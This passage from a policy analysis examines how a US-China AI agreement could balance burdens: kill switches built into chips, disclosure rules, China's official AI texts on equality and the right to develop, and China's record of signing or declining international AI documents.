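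But American companies design most of the best chips, so China would have to trust verification features made by its rival's companies. The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows how badly this could go. Nvidia made the H20 less powerful than its best chips so that it could sell it in China under US export limits. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster proposed a bill to make Nvidia build tracking into its chips to prevent smuggling, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025). In mid-July the Trump administration lifted a block on H20 sales, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

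About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. According to TRT World, the regulator said American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the summons to US lawmakers' calls for tracking. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the alleged backdoors and submit supporting documents.

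Nvidia denied that evening that its chips had backdoors or any means of remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* adds that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. The regulator may also have had commercial motives, since suspicion of Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers. But it objected to location tracking and remote shutdown, which are among the functions a chip-based treaty would need.

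The dispute is good evidence that Beijing would reject functions that only Washington could use, but weaker evidence about a reciprocal arrangement. The AI Futures Project has proposed one in its "Plan A". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a version in which each country could use kill switches in the other's data centres to destroy newly built computing capacity if the deal broke down. Alternatively, the United States would build new data centres in Mongolia and China would build some in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. Separate hardware to check that both sides comply would add an estimated 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

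Mutual kill switches would formally put both countries under the same rule, and a Chinese official could defend them more easily than American tracking on American chips. But China would still have to check that Nvidia had not hidden a second switch, and American inspectors would need to examine Huawei's chips. Devices that both countries design and attach to the outside of a server would avoid some of that suspicion, but they would reveal less about what happens inside the chip, so inspectors would still need other evidence.

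### Disclosure when one side is more open

Some identical rules would be harder on the United States. Suppose both countries require companies to disclose their new models' capabilities and serious failures. An American company that left something out would risk exposure by journalists, lawsuits, former employees or a congressional committee. A Chinese company would face fewer independent checks, and its government could order it to keep quiet. American companies would therefore probably reveal more, including information that helps Chinese developers.

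The difference is greatest for models that companies use internally before release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to slow down but whose new capabilities are temporarily hidden from rivals. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. Disclosure reduces that temptation only if both sides do it. Suppose companies normally hold a finished model for three months before release, and the rule requires them to announce it immediately. If American companies complied and Chinese companies waited until release, Beijing would learn of new American models three months before release, while Washington would get no advance notice of Chinese ones.

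Reporting confidentially to both governments would not make a false report easier to detect. Inspectors would need to interview staff and examine some training records in both countries to detect one.

### Changes that would even the burden

The changes below are suggestions, and none would make the burdens exactly equal.

| Rule | Effect on US developers | Effect on Chinese developers | Change that would even the burden |
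|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a fixed capability level | Stop first and lose their lead | Continue until they draw level | Require outside testing on the way up to the level |
| Stop on the same date | Keep their lead | Stay behind | Let followers advance part of the way in monitored data centres |
| Same yearly growth limit | Keep the ratio and gain a longer lead in months | Take longer to reach today's US level | Allow faster growth below a stated level |
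| Cap on each training run | Cancel their largest runs, but keep spare chips for research | Can grow to the cap if they get enough chips | Count data generation and large experiments, and allow chip sales to monitored sites |
| Limits on open weights | Lose little, since their best models are closed | Lose a main route to foreign users | Restrict only models that fail a named danger test |
| Security standards for weights | Have more to guard and more to gain | May be unable to secure rented sites abroad | Raise the standard with the model's capability |
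| Testing before release | Lose time on the newest models | May need more fixes, and face stricter tests for open weights | Share test methods in advance and set a time limit for testers |
| Verification in chips | Mostly use chips from US designers | Depend on a rival's designs | Use jointly designed devices in both countries |
| Public disclosure | Reveal more, under closer scrutiny | Face fewer independent checks | Exchange confidential reports at the same time, with spot checks |

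Drafters could write all of these changes without naming either country. For example, a faster growth rate could apply to any developer below the stated level. Both governments could then sign a text that sets the same rules for everyone and makes the burdens more nearly equal, though the United States would have to loosen some chip controls and China would have to admit inspectors.

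## Equality and the right to develop in China's official AI texts

An American lawyer might call a text equal if it names neither country and spreads the burden fairly. Chinese negotiators would also compare it with what their own government has published about equality in AI. Since 2023 China has issued a Global AI Governance Initiative and a Global AI Governance Action Plan, sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, and founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A Chinese standards committee published the third version of a domestic safety framework in September 2026. The table also includes an older China-sponsored UN resolution on the peaceful use of technology in general.

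| Text | Who holds the right | Who bears the duty | What it condemns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 76/234, December 2021 | All states, to technology for peaceful purposes | States that export technology | "Undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries |
| Initiative, October 2023 | Every country, to develop and use AI | All countries, and major ones especially in military AI | Exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures |
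| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Developing countries, to an equal chance to benefit | All states, which should cooperate and help | Nothing |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | All countries, especially poorer ones, to access AI | All countries on safety, and leading AI countries on assistance | Nothing, though it calls for fewer "technology barriers" |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | All humanity, to the benefits of AI | Member states, in terms the official summary does not give | Nothing in the official summary |
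| Safety Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Countries, to sovereignty and to not having to take sides | Mainly companies, according to the level of risk | Export controls that cut off supplies |

### Equal rights and "major countries"

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in Beijing on 18 October 2023. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English text states that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. "Social system" is the usual term in Chinese diplomacy for the difference between communist and liberal states. Including it means that, under the Initiative, other countries should not treat China differently because the Communist Party governs it.

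The word "develop" matters most for an agreement with the United States, because it means China can build its own models rather than only buy access to American ones.

The Initiative also places limits on this right. China wants developers to keep AI under human control at all times, and it supports testing systems according to their level of risk. A ceiling on training runs would therefore be compatible with the Initiative if it applied to everyone, because countries' rights would still be equal. An AI version of the NPT would be harder to reconcile with the Initiative, even if China were among the countries allowed to train frontier models. Kenya, for example, would lose that right because it was weak, and under the Initiative strength is not a reason for unequal rights. Beijing could still sign such a treaty, as it did with the NPT, but critics could quote the Initiative's statement on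 equal rights against China.

The Initiative also calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries. "Equal rules" seems to mean only that the same rules apply to every country. "Equal opportunities" is a bigger demand, because permission to train models is of little use to a country that cannot buy chips. The Initiative's next sentence calls for assistance to developing countries, which is unequal treatment in their favour. Chinese officials apparently see no conflict between these demands.

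The Initiative does distinguish between countries on military AI. It calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using it. The Chinese term for "major country" is 大国 (*daguo*), which means a large or powerful state. Chinese officials regularly use it for China, so Beijing could hardly claim that the passage covers only the United States.

China therefore combines equal rights with unequal duties in one document. This resembles its demand that the states with the largest nuclear arsenals disarm first, but the AI duty is much weaker. It applies to everyone, with extra emphasis on some, and calls only for an attitude, with no number, date or test for judging whether a major country has failed. It is still evidence that Chinese officials do not regard every difference in duties as discrimination.

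### What the English versions leave out or add

The Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, contains the Initiative and three later texts in Chinese and English. Some of the differences between the two languages affect who has a duty and what counts as a breach:

| Text | Chinese wording | Literal meaning | Official English |
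|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | 恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展 | Maliciously obstructing other countries' AI development | "obstruct other countries from developing AI" |
| Initiative | 恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链 | Maliciously cutting the global AI supply chain | "disrupting the global AI supply chain" |
| Initiative | 接受他国法律管辖 | Accepting the jurisdiction of other countries' laws | No equivalent |
| Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | 发展中国家 | Developing countries | "fellow developing countries" |

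The word "maliciously" narrows the condemnation in the Chinese text. A government that withheld a chip for a good security reason could argue that it had no malicious intent. CCTV's August 2026 post made a similar distinction between security threats and competition. The narrower wording also suits China, which restricts its own rare earth exports and says it does so for security. The English version of the Initiative omits the word and so seems to oppose every restriction that holds another country back. A translator may have dropped the adverb for style, so the omission doesn't support strong conclusions, but American negotiators who read only the English could think that Beijing's position is more absolute than it is.

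Both versions say that anyone supplying AI to another country must respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws, but only the Chinese version says suppliers must also accept the jurisdiction of those laws. This duty would apply equally to OpenAI and Alibaba in Brazil.

The English version of the capacity-building plan uses the word "fellow" ten times, placing China among the developing countries it offers to help. The Chinese version does not include China among them. China can thus call itself a developing country when it addresses poorer states in English, and a leading AI power when its foreign ministry describes the talks with Washington.

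### What "non-discriminatory" refers to

The Initiative's principle of non-discrimination is mainly about bias in AI products. The Initiative says developers should avoid prejudice based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender when they collect data and design algorithms. The Chinese word translated as "nationalities" is 国别, which can mean treating people or things differently according to their country. A Chinese official could interpret it broadly to cover American companies that refuse to serve users in China, but the passage is a poor basis for a claim about treaty duties.

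The Shanghai Declaration, which China issued at its World AI Conference in July 2024, comes closer to addressing equal obligations. It calls on countries to ensure equal rights, opportunities and rules in developing and using AI "without any form of discrimination". This call appears in the chapter on promoting development, alongside calls to avoid technical barriers and distribute AI infrastructure fairly, but not in the chapter on safety.

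UN resolution 78/311, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote three days earlier, applies the word to trade and investment, calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI outside the military. The United States co-sponsored the resolution and evidently did not think the phrase obliged it to lift its chip controls. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and a government that believes its controls are fair can sincerely support such language.

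The capacity-building plan is the exception, because it applies "fairness and nondiscrimination" to safety rules. It supports common methods of assessing AI risk, developed under the UN, that "take into account the interests of developing countries". Even there, the aim is for others to consider poorer countries' interests when writing the rules, and such rules could well give those countries lighter duties.

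Many other Chinese statements also concern decision-making. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 15 September 2026 that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone, and that the UN should play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, *What can China-US cooperation contribute*, warns regional bodies against letting one country write the rules and set "excessively high entry thresholds" that squeeze others' development. By that standard, a rule that applies equally to all countries can be unfair if only rich ones can afford to comply. The newspaper does not speak for the government, but the argument is consistent with the official texts.

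In these documents, "non-discriminatory" mostly refers to access to technology and markets and a say in decisions. None defines it as identical obligations. The phrase "equal rules" comes closest, but China does not explain whether it means the same duties for everyone or an equal part in writing the rules.

An agreement could give the United States and China the same testing duty and still fall short of equality as China's official AI texts use the term, if China could not buy the chips it needs or if only American institutes wrote the tests. Heavier duties for the United States would not violate that standard. This is an inference from texts addressed to the whole world, and Chinese negotiators might define equality more narrowly in a bilateral deal.

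### The same argument about export controls in 2021

China made the argument about access before it issued any of its AI texts. The General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/234, on materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, in December 2021. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. The resolution urges states not to keep restrictions that are incompatible with the obligations they have undertaken, and notes with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist.

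The reasoning starts from bargains like the NPT's, in which states give up a weapon and keep the right to peaceful technology. If a group of exporters then refuses to sell them that technology, those states have given up the weapon without getting the technology in return. China had already made this complaint about the Australia Group.

The argument is weaker for AI, because no treaty gives states a right to AI chips in return for safety duties. The Initiative, which asserts an equal right to develop AI, is China's own declaration. But if China accepted limits and inspections in an agreement with the United States, its officials could argue, as in 2021, that remaining chip controls must be compatible with the new agreement. Washington would probably want a clause establishing that the agreement does not affect export controls, and China's record suggests that this clause would be among the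 hardest to agree on.

### Leading countries in the Action Plan

The Action Plan of July 2025 has thirteen points and is milder in tone than the Initiative. It omits the Initiative's sentence about exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures, and its formula of equal rights, opportunities and rules. China instead calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", without identifying who created them.

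On open-source software and shared resources, the plan also aims for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". China thereby concedes that some technology is sensitive and need not flow freely. American officials could quote the word in defense of chip controls, though the two governments would disagree about whether a chip for training language models is sensitive.

The plan's safety duties apply to all countries, which should assess risks early, sort systems into categories and levels, share information about threats, prepare emergency responses and work out how to trace AI services. A bilateral agreement could use the same wording to apply most of these duties to both sides.

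The duties differ between countries only on assistance. China encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing ones by building infrastructure and joint laboratories, training people, creating datasets and setting up platforms through which countries recognise each other's safety assessments. China does not say which countries are leading, but it clearly means to be one of them, since it has promised the same kinds of help. For example, it promised in the capacity-building plan to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

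A leading country therefore has to share more, but it has no duty to limit its own AI development. The leader-first duties that would burden the United States least, such as sharing test methods, fit this approach well. The approach offers no precedent for limiting American training runs earlier than Chinese ones.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, the day it published the Action Plan. CGTN (2026) reported the official motive as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. The proposal was not formally approved that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. A year later, Xi argued that AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" and not one country's "solo performance".

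Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance on AI. The ministry's summary contains no safety duty, limit on development or voting rule.

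The World AI Cooperation Organization's 29 founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam as signing on 31 July. The United States is not a member.

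*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, noted after the signing that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. It has a headquarters and members, but it isn't yet clear what it will do. If each member has one vote, Togo would have as much say as China, and WAICO would match China's language about equality better than most international bodies do. A permanent seat or a veto for the host country would give developing countries a reason to doubt that language.

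### Export controls as a safety risk in Framework 3.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework is mainly a domestic document. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi's talks at the White House. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), the committee drafted it under the guidance of the national internet regulator, and the framework series implements the Global AI Governance Initiative.

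TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has less diplomatic weight than the Initiative, but it covers the dangers of AI in much more detail than the diplomatic texts do. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) described version 2.0 as an account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. In its preface, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that speeds up its own improvement, possibly beyond human control. It still calls innovation and development the first priority.

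China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 bases duties on the risk and on each party's role, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on the website of China's state radio. Companies carry the main responsibility and should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, while governments write the rules and monitor the results. A deputy director at one of the institutes that drafted the framework told state media that China also stresses multilateral cooperation and help for the Global South. The account does not tie a company's safety duties to how rich or advanced its country is.

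The principles include a short one on openness, joint governance and shared benefits, but other parts of the text matter most for the talks with Washington. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, cites clause 2.1.4(c), which lists supply cut-offs caused by some countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI. It also cites an appendix on trustworthy AI that includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

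DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) shows that version 1.0 already listed supply-chain security among the inherent risks, alongside backdoors and weaknesses in computing infrastructure. China's regulators have thus treated dependence on foreign chips as a safety problem for at least two years.

This makes it harder to keep chips out of the safety talks, which is what Sheehan and others recommend. If the two governments began by listing the AI risks they both want to reduce, China could put American export controls on the list and cite its own safety framework. OhmyNews concludes that the two countries enter negotiations with different definitions of the threat. Officials in both countries worry about technology that escapes human control, but Chinese officials also worry about technology that disturbs the order of the state and society, and they count American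 controls among the causes. American officials would probably see this as a trade complaint presented as a safety concern, although a hospital that cannot replace its chips does have a reliability problem, regardless of who caused it.

### No official text applies CBDR to AI

The climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities does not appear in the Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration, the capacity-building plan or the Action Plan, in Chinese or English. The experts who proposed differentiated duties at the World Internet Conference in 2025 went further than their government has in these texts.

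The official wording closest to differentiated obligations is in the Action Plan, which calls for respect for "developmental differences" in digital governance and for help from leading AI countries. Both recognise that countries differ, but neither calls for leading countries to restrain their own AI development, whereas the climate convention calls for developed countries to take the lead in cutting emissions.

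This negative finding covers the four texts up to July 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) names two newer texts that the finding does not cover, both from the 2026 World AI Conference: an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan.

Beijing may be avoiding the phrase because it does not want the "developing" label that would come with lighter duties. Another possible reason is that the principle starts from a shared duty to limit something harmful, whereas Chinese officials present AI first as an opportunity that everyone should have. They have not ruled out the principle, though, and the English wording "fellow developing countries" would help them if they later wanted to claim it.

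### A principle or a tactic

China may hold these views about equality on principle, or it may have chosen the language to win over developing countries and oppose American chip controls. Some evidence supports each reading.

The argument about access is much older than the dispute over AI chips. China made it about chemicals in the 1990s and about peaceful technology in general in December 2021, ten months before the United States imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips for China. Chinese officials continue to make it. On 16 November 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered a declaration on protecting AI supply chains by the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, by objecting to ideological lines and closed "small circles", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). The Initiative had used nearly the same words three years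 earlier.

But a government can repeat an argument for decades because it is useful. China was a target of Western technology controls throughout that time, so its consistency does not show whether it is acting on principle or interest. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, linked the two in September. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」* reports that he listed monopoly as one of six AI risks. He accused "relevant countries" of invoking national security to hold others back through company blacklists, technology controls, a monopoly on industry standards and closed-source ecosystems. Nearly all of these are American practices that hurt Chinese companies.

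Some Chinese scholars write openly about the diplomatic benefits. In *"主权人工智能"在"全球南方"的兴起及中国的合作应对*, Zhang and Chen (2026), of Fudan University, describe China as a natural member of the Global South. They write that by offering equal cooperation and open-source models adapted to local use, China unites developing countries to increase their say in governance. Foreign reporters saw a similar aim in the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* called a counterweight to Western rule-making.

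The Initiative's timing is weak evidence that it was a tactical response to US chip controls. Xi announced it one day after the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, but his officials cannot have written it overnight, and the first controls were already a year old. The Action Plan is better evidence against a purely tactical reading. China published it three days after the Trump administration released its own AI plan, which promised American dominance and tighter enforcement of export controls. That was an easy moment to attack Washington, yet the Action Plan omits the earlier condemnation. The omission may have been a tactic to attract more countries, but such a tactic would be aimed more at developing countries than at chips.

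China has a mixed record of upholding equality and the right to develop when doing so is inconvenient. It defends its privileged status under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, at least for now, and restricts exports of materials that other countries' industries need. But its companies have published model weights that anyone can use, including American rivals, partly to win users. The voting rules of the new organisation will be a better test, because China would lose some control if votes were equal.

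There is stronger evidence that Beijing sincerely objects to other countries denying it technology than that it believes in equal rights for all states. This distinction may matter little in the talks with Washington, because China has now promised equality to 37 countries in a Shanghai-based organisation. If it signed an agreement that openly gave the United States a greater right to develop AI, it would have to explain that to all of them, whatever its officials privately believe.

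## What China has signed, refused and proposed on AI

From February 2023 to September 2026, China had to decide whether to accept at least eleven international documents on AI. It accepted seven and turned down four. None of the eleven is legally binding, limits model training or provides for inspections of laboratories.

| Document | What states undertook | Same for every state? | Led by | China |
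|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action on military AI, February 2023 | Use military AI responsibly and draw up national strategies | Yes | Netherlands and South Korea | Joined |
| Declaration on military AI, February 2023, revised in November | Review systems for legality, train operators, test, and be able to switch systems off | Yes | United States | Declined |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Study the risks of frontier AI together and base policy on risk | Yes, but frontier developers have a stronger responsibility | Britain | Joined |
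| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Promote safe civilian AI | Yes, plus help for developing countries | United States | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, May 2024 | Work out when a frontier model's risks become severe | Yes | South Korea and Britain | Took part, did not sign |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Cooperate on building AI capacity | Yes, plus help for developing countries | China | Proposed |
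| Seoul blueprint for military AI, September 2024 | Assess risks, keep people responsible, keep human control over nuclear weapons | Yes | South Korea | Took part, declined |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | China and the United States | Agreed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Yes | France | Joined |
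| A Coruña principles on military AI, February 2026 | Keep clear chains of command, test systems, train staff | Yes | Spain | Declined |
| Bilateral statements, May and September 2026 | Hold a dialogue and set up a channel for incidents | Yes | China and the United States | Agreed |

Chinese officials explained some of these decisions. At The Hague, China endorsed the Dutch and South Korean call to action, but not the declaration that the United States launched there. Its representative, Tan Jian, urged countries to oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI and to work through the United Nations. At Bletchley, the vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated the line about equal rights from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had issued two weeks earlier. According to Sim, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*,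 the Bletchley Declaration was the first international agreement both countries had signed since one on Arctic fishing in 2018.

Beijing said much less about its refusals. After the Seoul military summit, the foreign ministry made only general remarks about remaining constructive. The United States also turned down two of the eleven, the Paris statement and the A Coruña principles, so China's absence from A Coruña can't simply be a reaction to American leadership.

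China was not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in November 2024, but its absence does not necessarily mean it refused to join. China founded its own counterpart, CnAISDA, three months later, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

### What predicts a yes

China accepted seven of the eleven documents, so a useful explanation must predict its decisions more accurately than a guess that it always accepts.

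| Explanation: China accepts a document if... | Correct | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|
| it sets the same duties for all states | 7 of 11 | All four refusals |
| China wrote or co-wrote it | 7 of 11 | The Hague, Bletchley, the US-led UN resolution, Paris |
| it comes from the UN or from bilateral talks | 8 of 11 | The Hague, Bletchley, Paris |
| it requires no specific new practice | 10 of 11 | The 2026 incident channel |

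All eleven documents treat the United States and China the same, so symmetry doesn't predict which ones China will sign. Identical duties are clearly not enough to win its signature. Nobody has yet offered China an AI document that gives the two countries different duties, so it is unknown whether identical duties are necessary.

Authorship explains China's choices no better. The United States led both the military declaration that China refused and the UN resolution that China co-sponsored. Washington also proposed the incident channel, according to Bessent, and Beijing agreed to it within a week. Company commitments are somewhat better evidence that authorship matters. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign a set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar set written by a Chinese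 industry association.

Venue predicts China's decisions slightly better. China accepted all four documents from the UN or bilateral talks, but only three of the seven from elsewhere. The best evidence is that China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint of September 2024, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi affirmed almost the same point with Biden in Lima. That point therefore cannot have been the obstacle. China may have objected to something else in the blueprint, or Xi may have preferred to make the promise as one of two equals rather than as one of more than sixty endorsers.

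The best explanation is that China joins agreements that require little of it. The documents it joined at The Hague, Bletchley and Paris contain general aims. The three military documents it refused describe practices that its armed forces would have to adopt, and the Seoul safety statement would have started work on thresholds for its developers. The incident channel is the one exception, because each government will need a way to collect reports from its companies. But the two governments have not yet said which incidents count, so it is unclear how much this will require.

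Eleven cases are too few to settle the matter, because anyone who tries four explanations on so few documents will probably find one that seems to fit. "Specific new practice" is also a judgement made after the outcomes were known. Someone who thought the Seoul safety statement was as vague as the Bletchley Declaration would find that the cost explanation fits nine cases, only one more than venue. The cases are not independent either, since China and the United States co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions within four months, which looks like an exchange of courtesies.

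More importantly, all eleven documents constrain China far less than a cap on training runs would. They are reasonable evidence that China will sign general statements alongside almost any other country, but very weak evidence of how it would respond to a restrictive agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, under which China admitted inspectors, is a better guide to that, although it covers a different subject.

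### A narrow ban and an undefined promise

China's proposals on military AI suggest the same concern with how much an agreement would restrict it. In 2018 it said at UN talks on autonomous weapons that it wanted a short treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would have applied to every state, but China's definition covered only weapons that no human could stop once launched, that killed indiscriminately, and that could learn to exceed what their makers expected. Few armies want such a weapon, and states could still have developed one, because the proposal banned only its use.

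The understanding that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 is even vaguer. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. An army whose officers already approve its operations could meet the first requirement without changing anything, but having to confirm each strike might rule out some defences against missiles and drones.

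Trump was similarly vague about the AI discussion. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". Such a promise commits neither president to any specific action, so it is not good evidence that China accepts limits on military AI.

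### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development combined with continued chip controls, a more demanding proposal for Beijing than earlier ones. Several news reports soon described Beijing as rejecting a slowdown, but the official statements are less definite.

Asked about the essay on the Monday, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun objected to Amodei's treatment of China as "fearmongering". The next day, when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers, he said the "incredible speed" of AI's development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat. He added that China puts equal emphasis on development and security. In the remarks the press quoted, he neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace.

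Journalists summarised Guo's reply differently. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, wrote that Beijing had dismissed the idea of slowing the technology. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) described a reply to the part of the essay about holding China back. Amodei had asked for both, so either summary is defensible. But a government can object to a plan that keeps it behind without objecting to a limit that binds its rival equally, and Guo's words do not rule out that position.

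The Korea Times traces one of the most quoted phrases, "Cold War playbook", to an editorial in Global Times, not to the foreign ministry. The headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes the accusation to Beijing. Global Times editorials are often harsher than ministry statements. They are good evidence of how the party wants readers to see Amodei's essay, but not of China's negotiating position.

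The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published his essay on six risks of AI on 13 September, the day after Amodei's. Rao reports that the risks include a threat to the security of China's political regime. According to The Korea Times, Chen also warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten institutional and ideological security.

He fears that advanced American models endanger China's infrastructure. This gives Beijing a reason to oppose a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, because China would be exposed for longer to foreign models more capable than its own. The same argument could favour a ceiling that allowed China to catch up. This is an inference from his list of dangers, as the reported passages of the essay do not discuss how fast AI should develop.

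Chinese officials have consistently called for human control of AI. MIRI has collected statements going back to 2023, when China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2026 Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence and has every reason to look for quotations that support one, but no serving official in its memo asks for slower development. The only person in the memo who supports a pause is a scientist, Zeng Yi, who signed an open letter calling for one in 2023.

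On this evidence, Chinese negotiators would fairly readily accept a duty to keep AI agents under control and shut down any that escape. Slowing an industry is a much bigger commitment than stopping a system that has gone wrong, so they would need much more persuading to accept a limit on how fast Chinese companies may improve their models, particularly if chip controls stayed in place.

### The official line after the September summit

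After the White House summit, Beijing supported the dialogue with Washington but did not want it to replace the UN. On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral talks would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He answered that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also called the talks an "important pathway", in the translation used in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

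The foreign minister, Wang Yi, addressed access to technology less directly. On 13 November he told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should cooperate more on AI and oppose turning everything into a matter of security or politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Chinese diplomats often use this language about export controls. In the published summary, he did not make removing those controls a condition for the AI talks.

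China linked military AI governance and export controls more openly in its dealings with the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes essential machines for producing advanced chips. In November, Wang and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN. They also agreed to keep talking about export controls, according to Elbalad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي* (2026). China had refused to endorse the last two documents from the series of military AI summits that the Netherlands started. Beijing is evidently still willing to discuss military AI with the Dutch, and it continues to prefer the UN.

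### Terms that Chinese experts consider workable

Chinese scholars have been more specific than officials about what an agreement could contain. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) do not speak for the government, but they know the American arguments well because the center has held unofficial talks on military AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

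Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, published *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Sun wants to begin with less sensitive subjects, because distrust and the difficulty of verification make openness about nuclear forces unlikely soon. On military AI, Sun argues that the two governments should build on principles they already share before attempting technical cooperation. Sun suggests that they could invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 nuclear commitment, and that scholars and retired officers could discuss extending it to other strategic weapons.

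Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests dividing those systems into steps, from deployment to the decision to fire, and identifying the risk of using AI at each. The United States and China could then look for red lines both accept. For example, they might permit AI that filters radar data but not AI that recommends a launch. The same rules would apply to both countries, and neither would have to reveal how many weapons it has.

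For civilian AI, Sun proposes a shared system of risk levels that other countries would also accept. He denies that this would create a "G2", a world run by two powers, and says that cooperation reflects responsibilities arising from the two countries' "respective capabilities". The phrase resembles the capacity argument in the climate convention, but Sun applies it to China and the United States together, as two states that can do more than others, and does not use it to ask more of the United States than of China.

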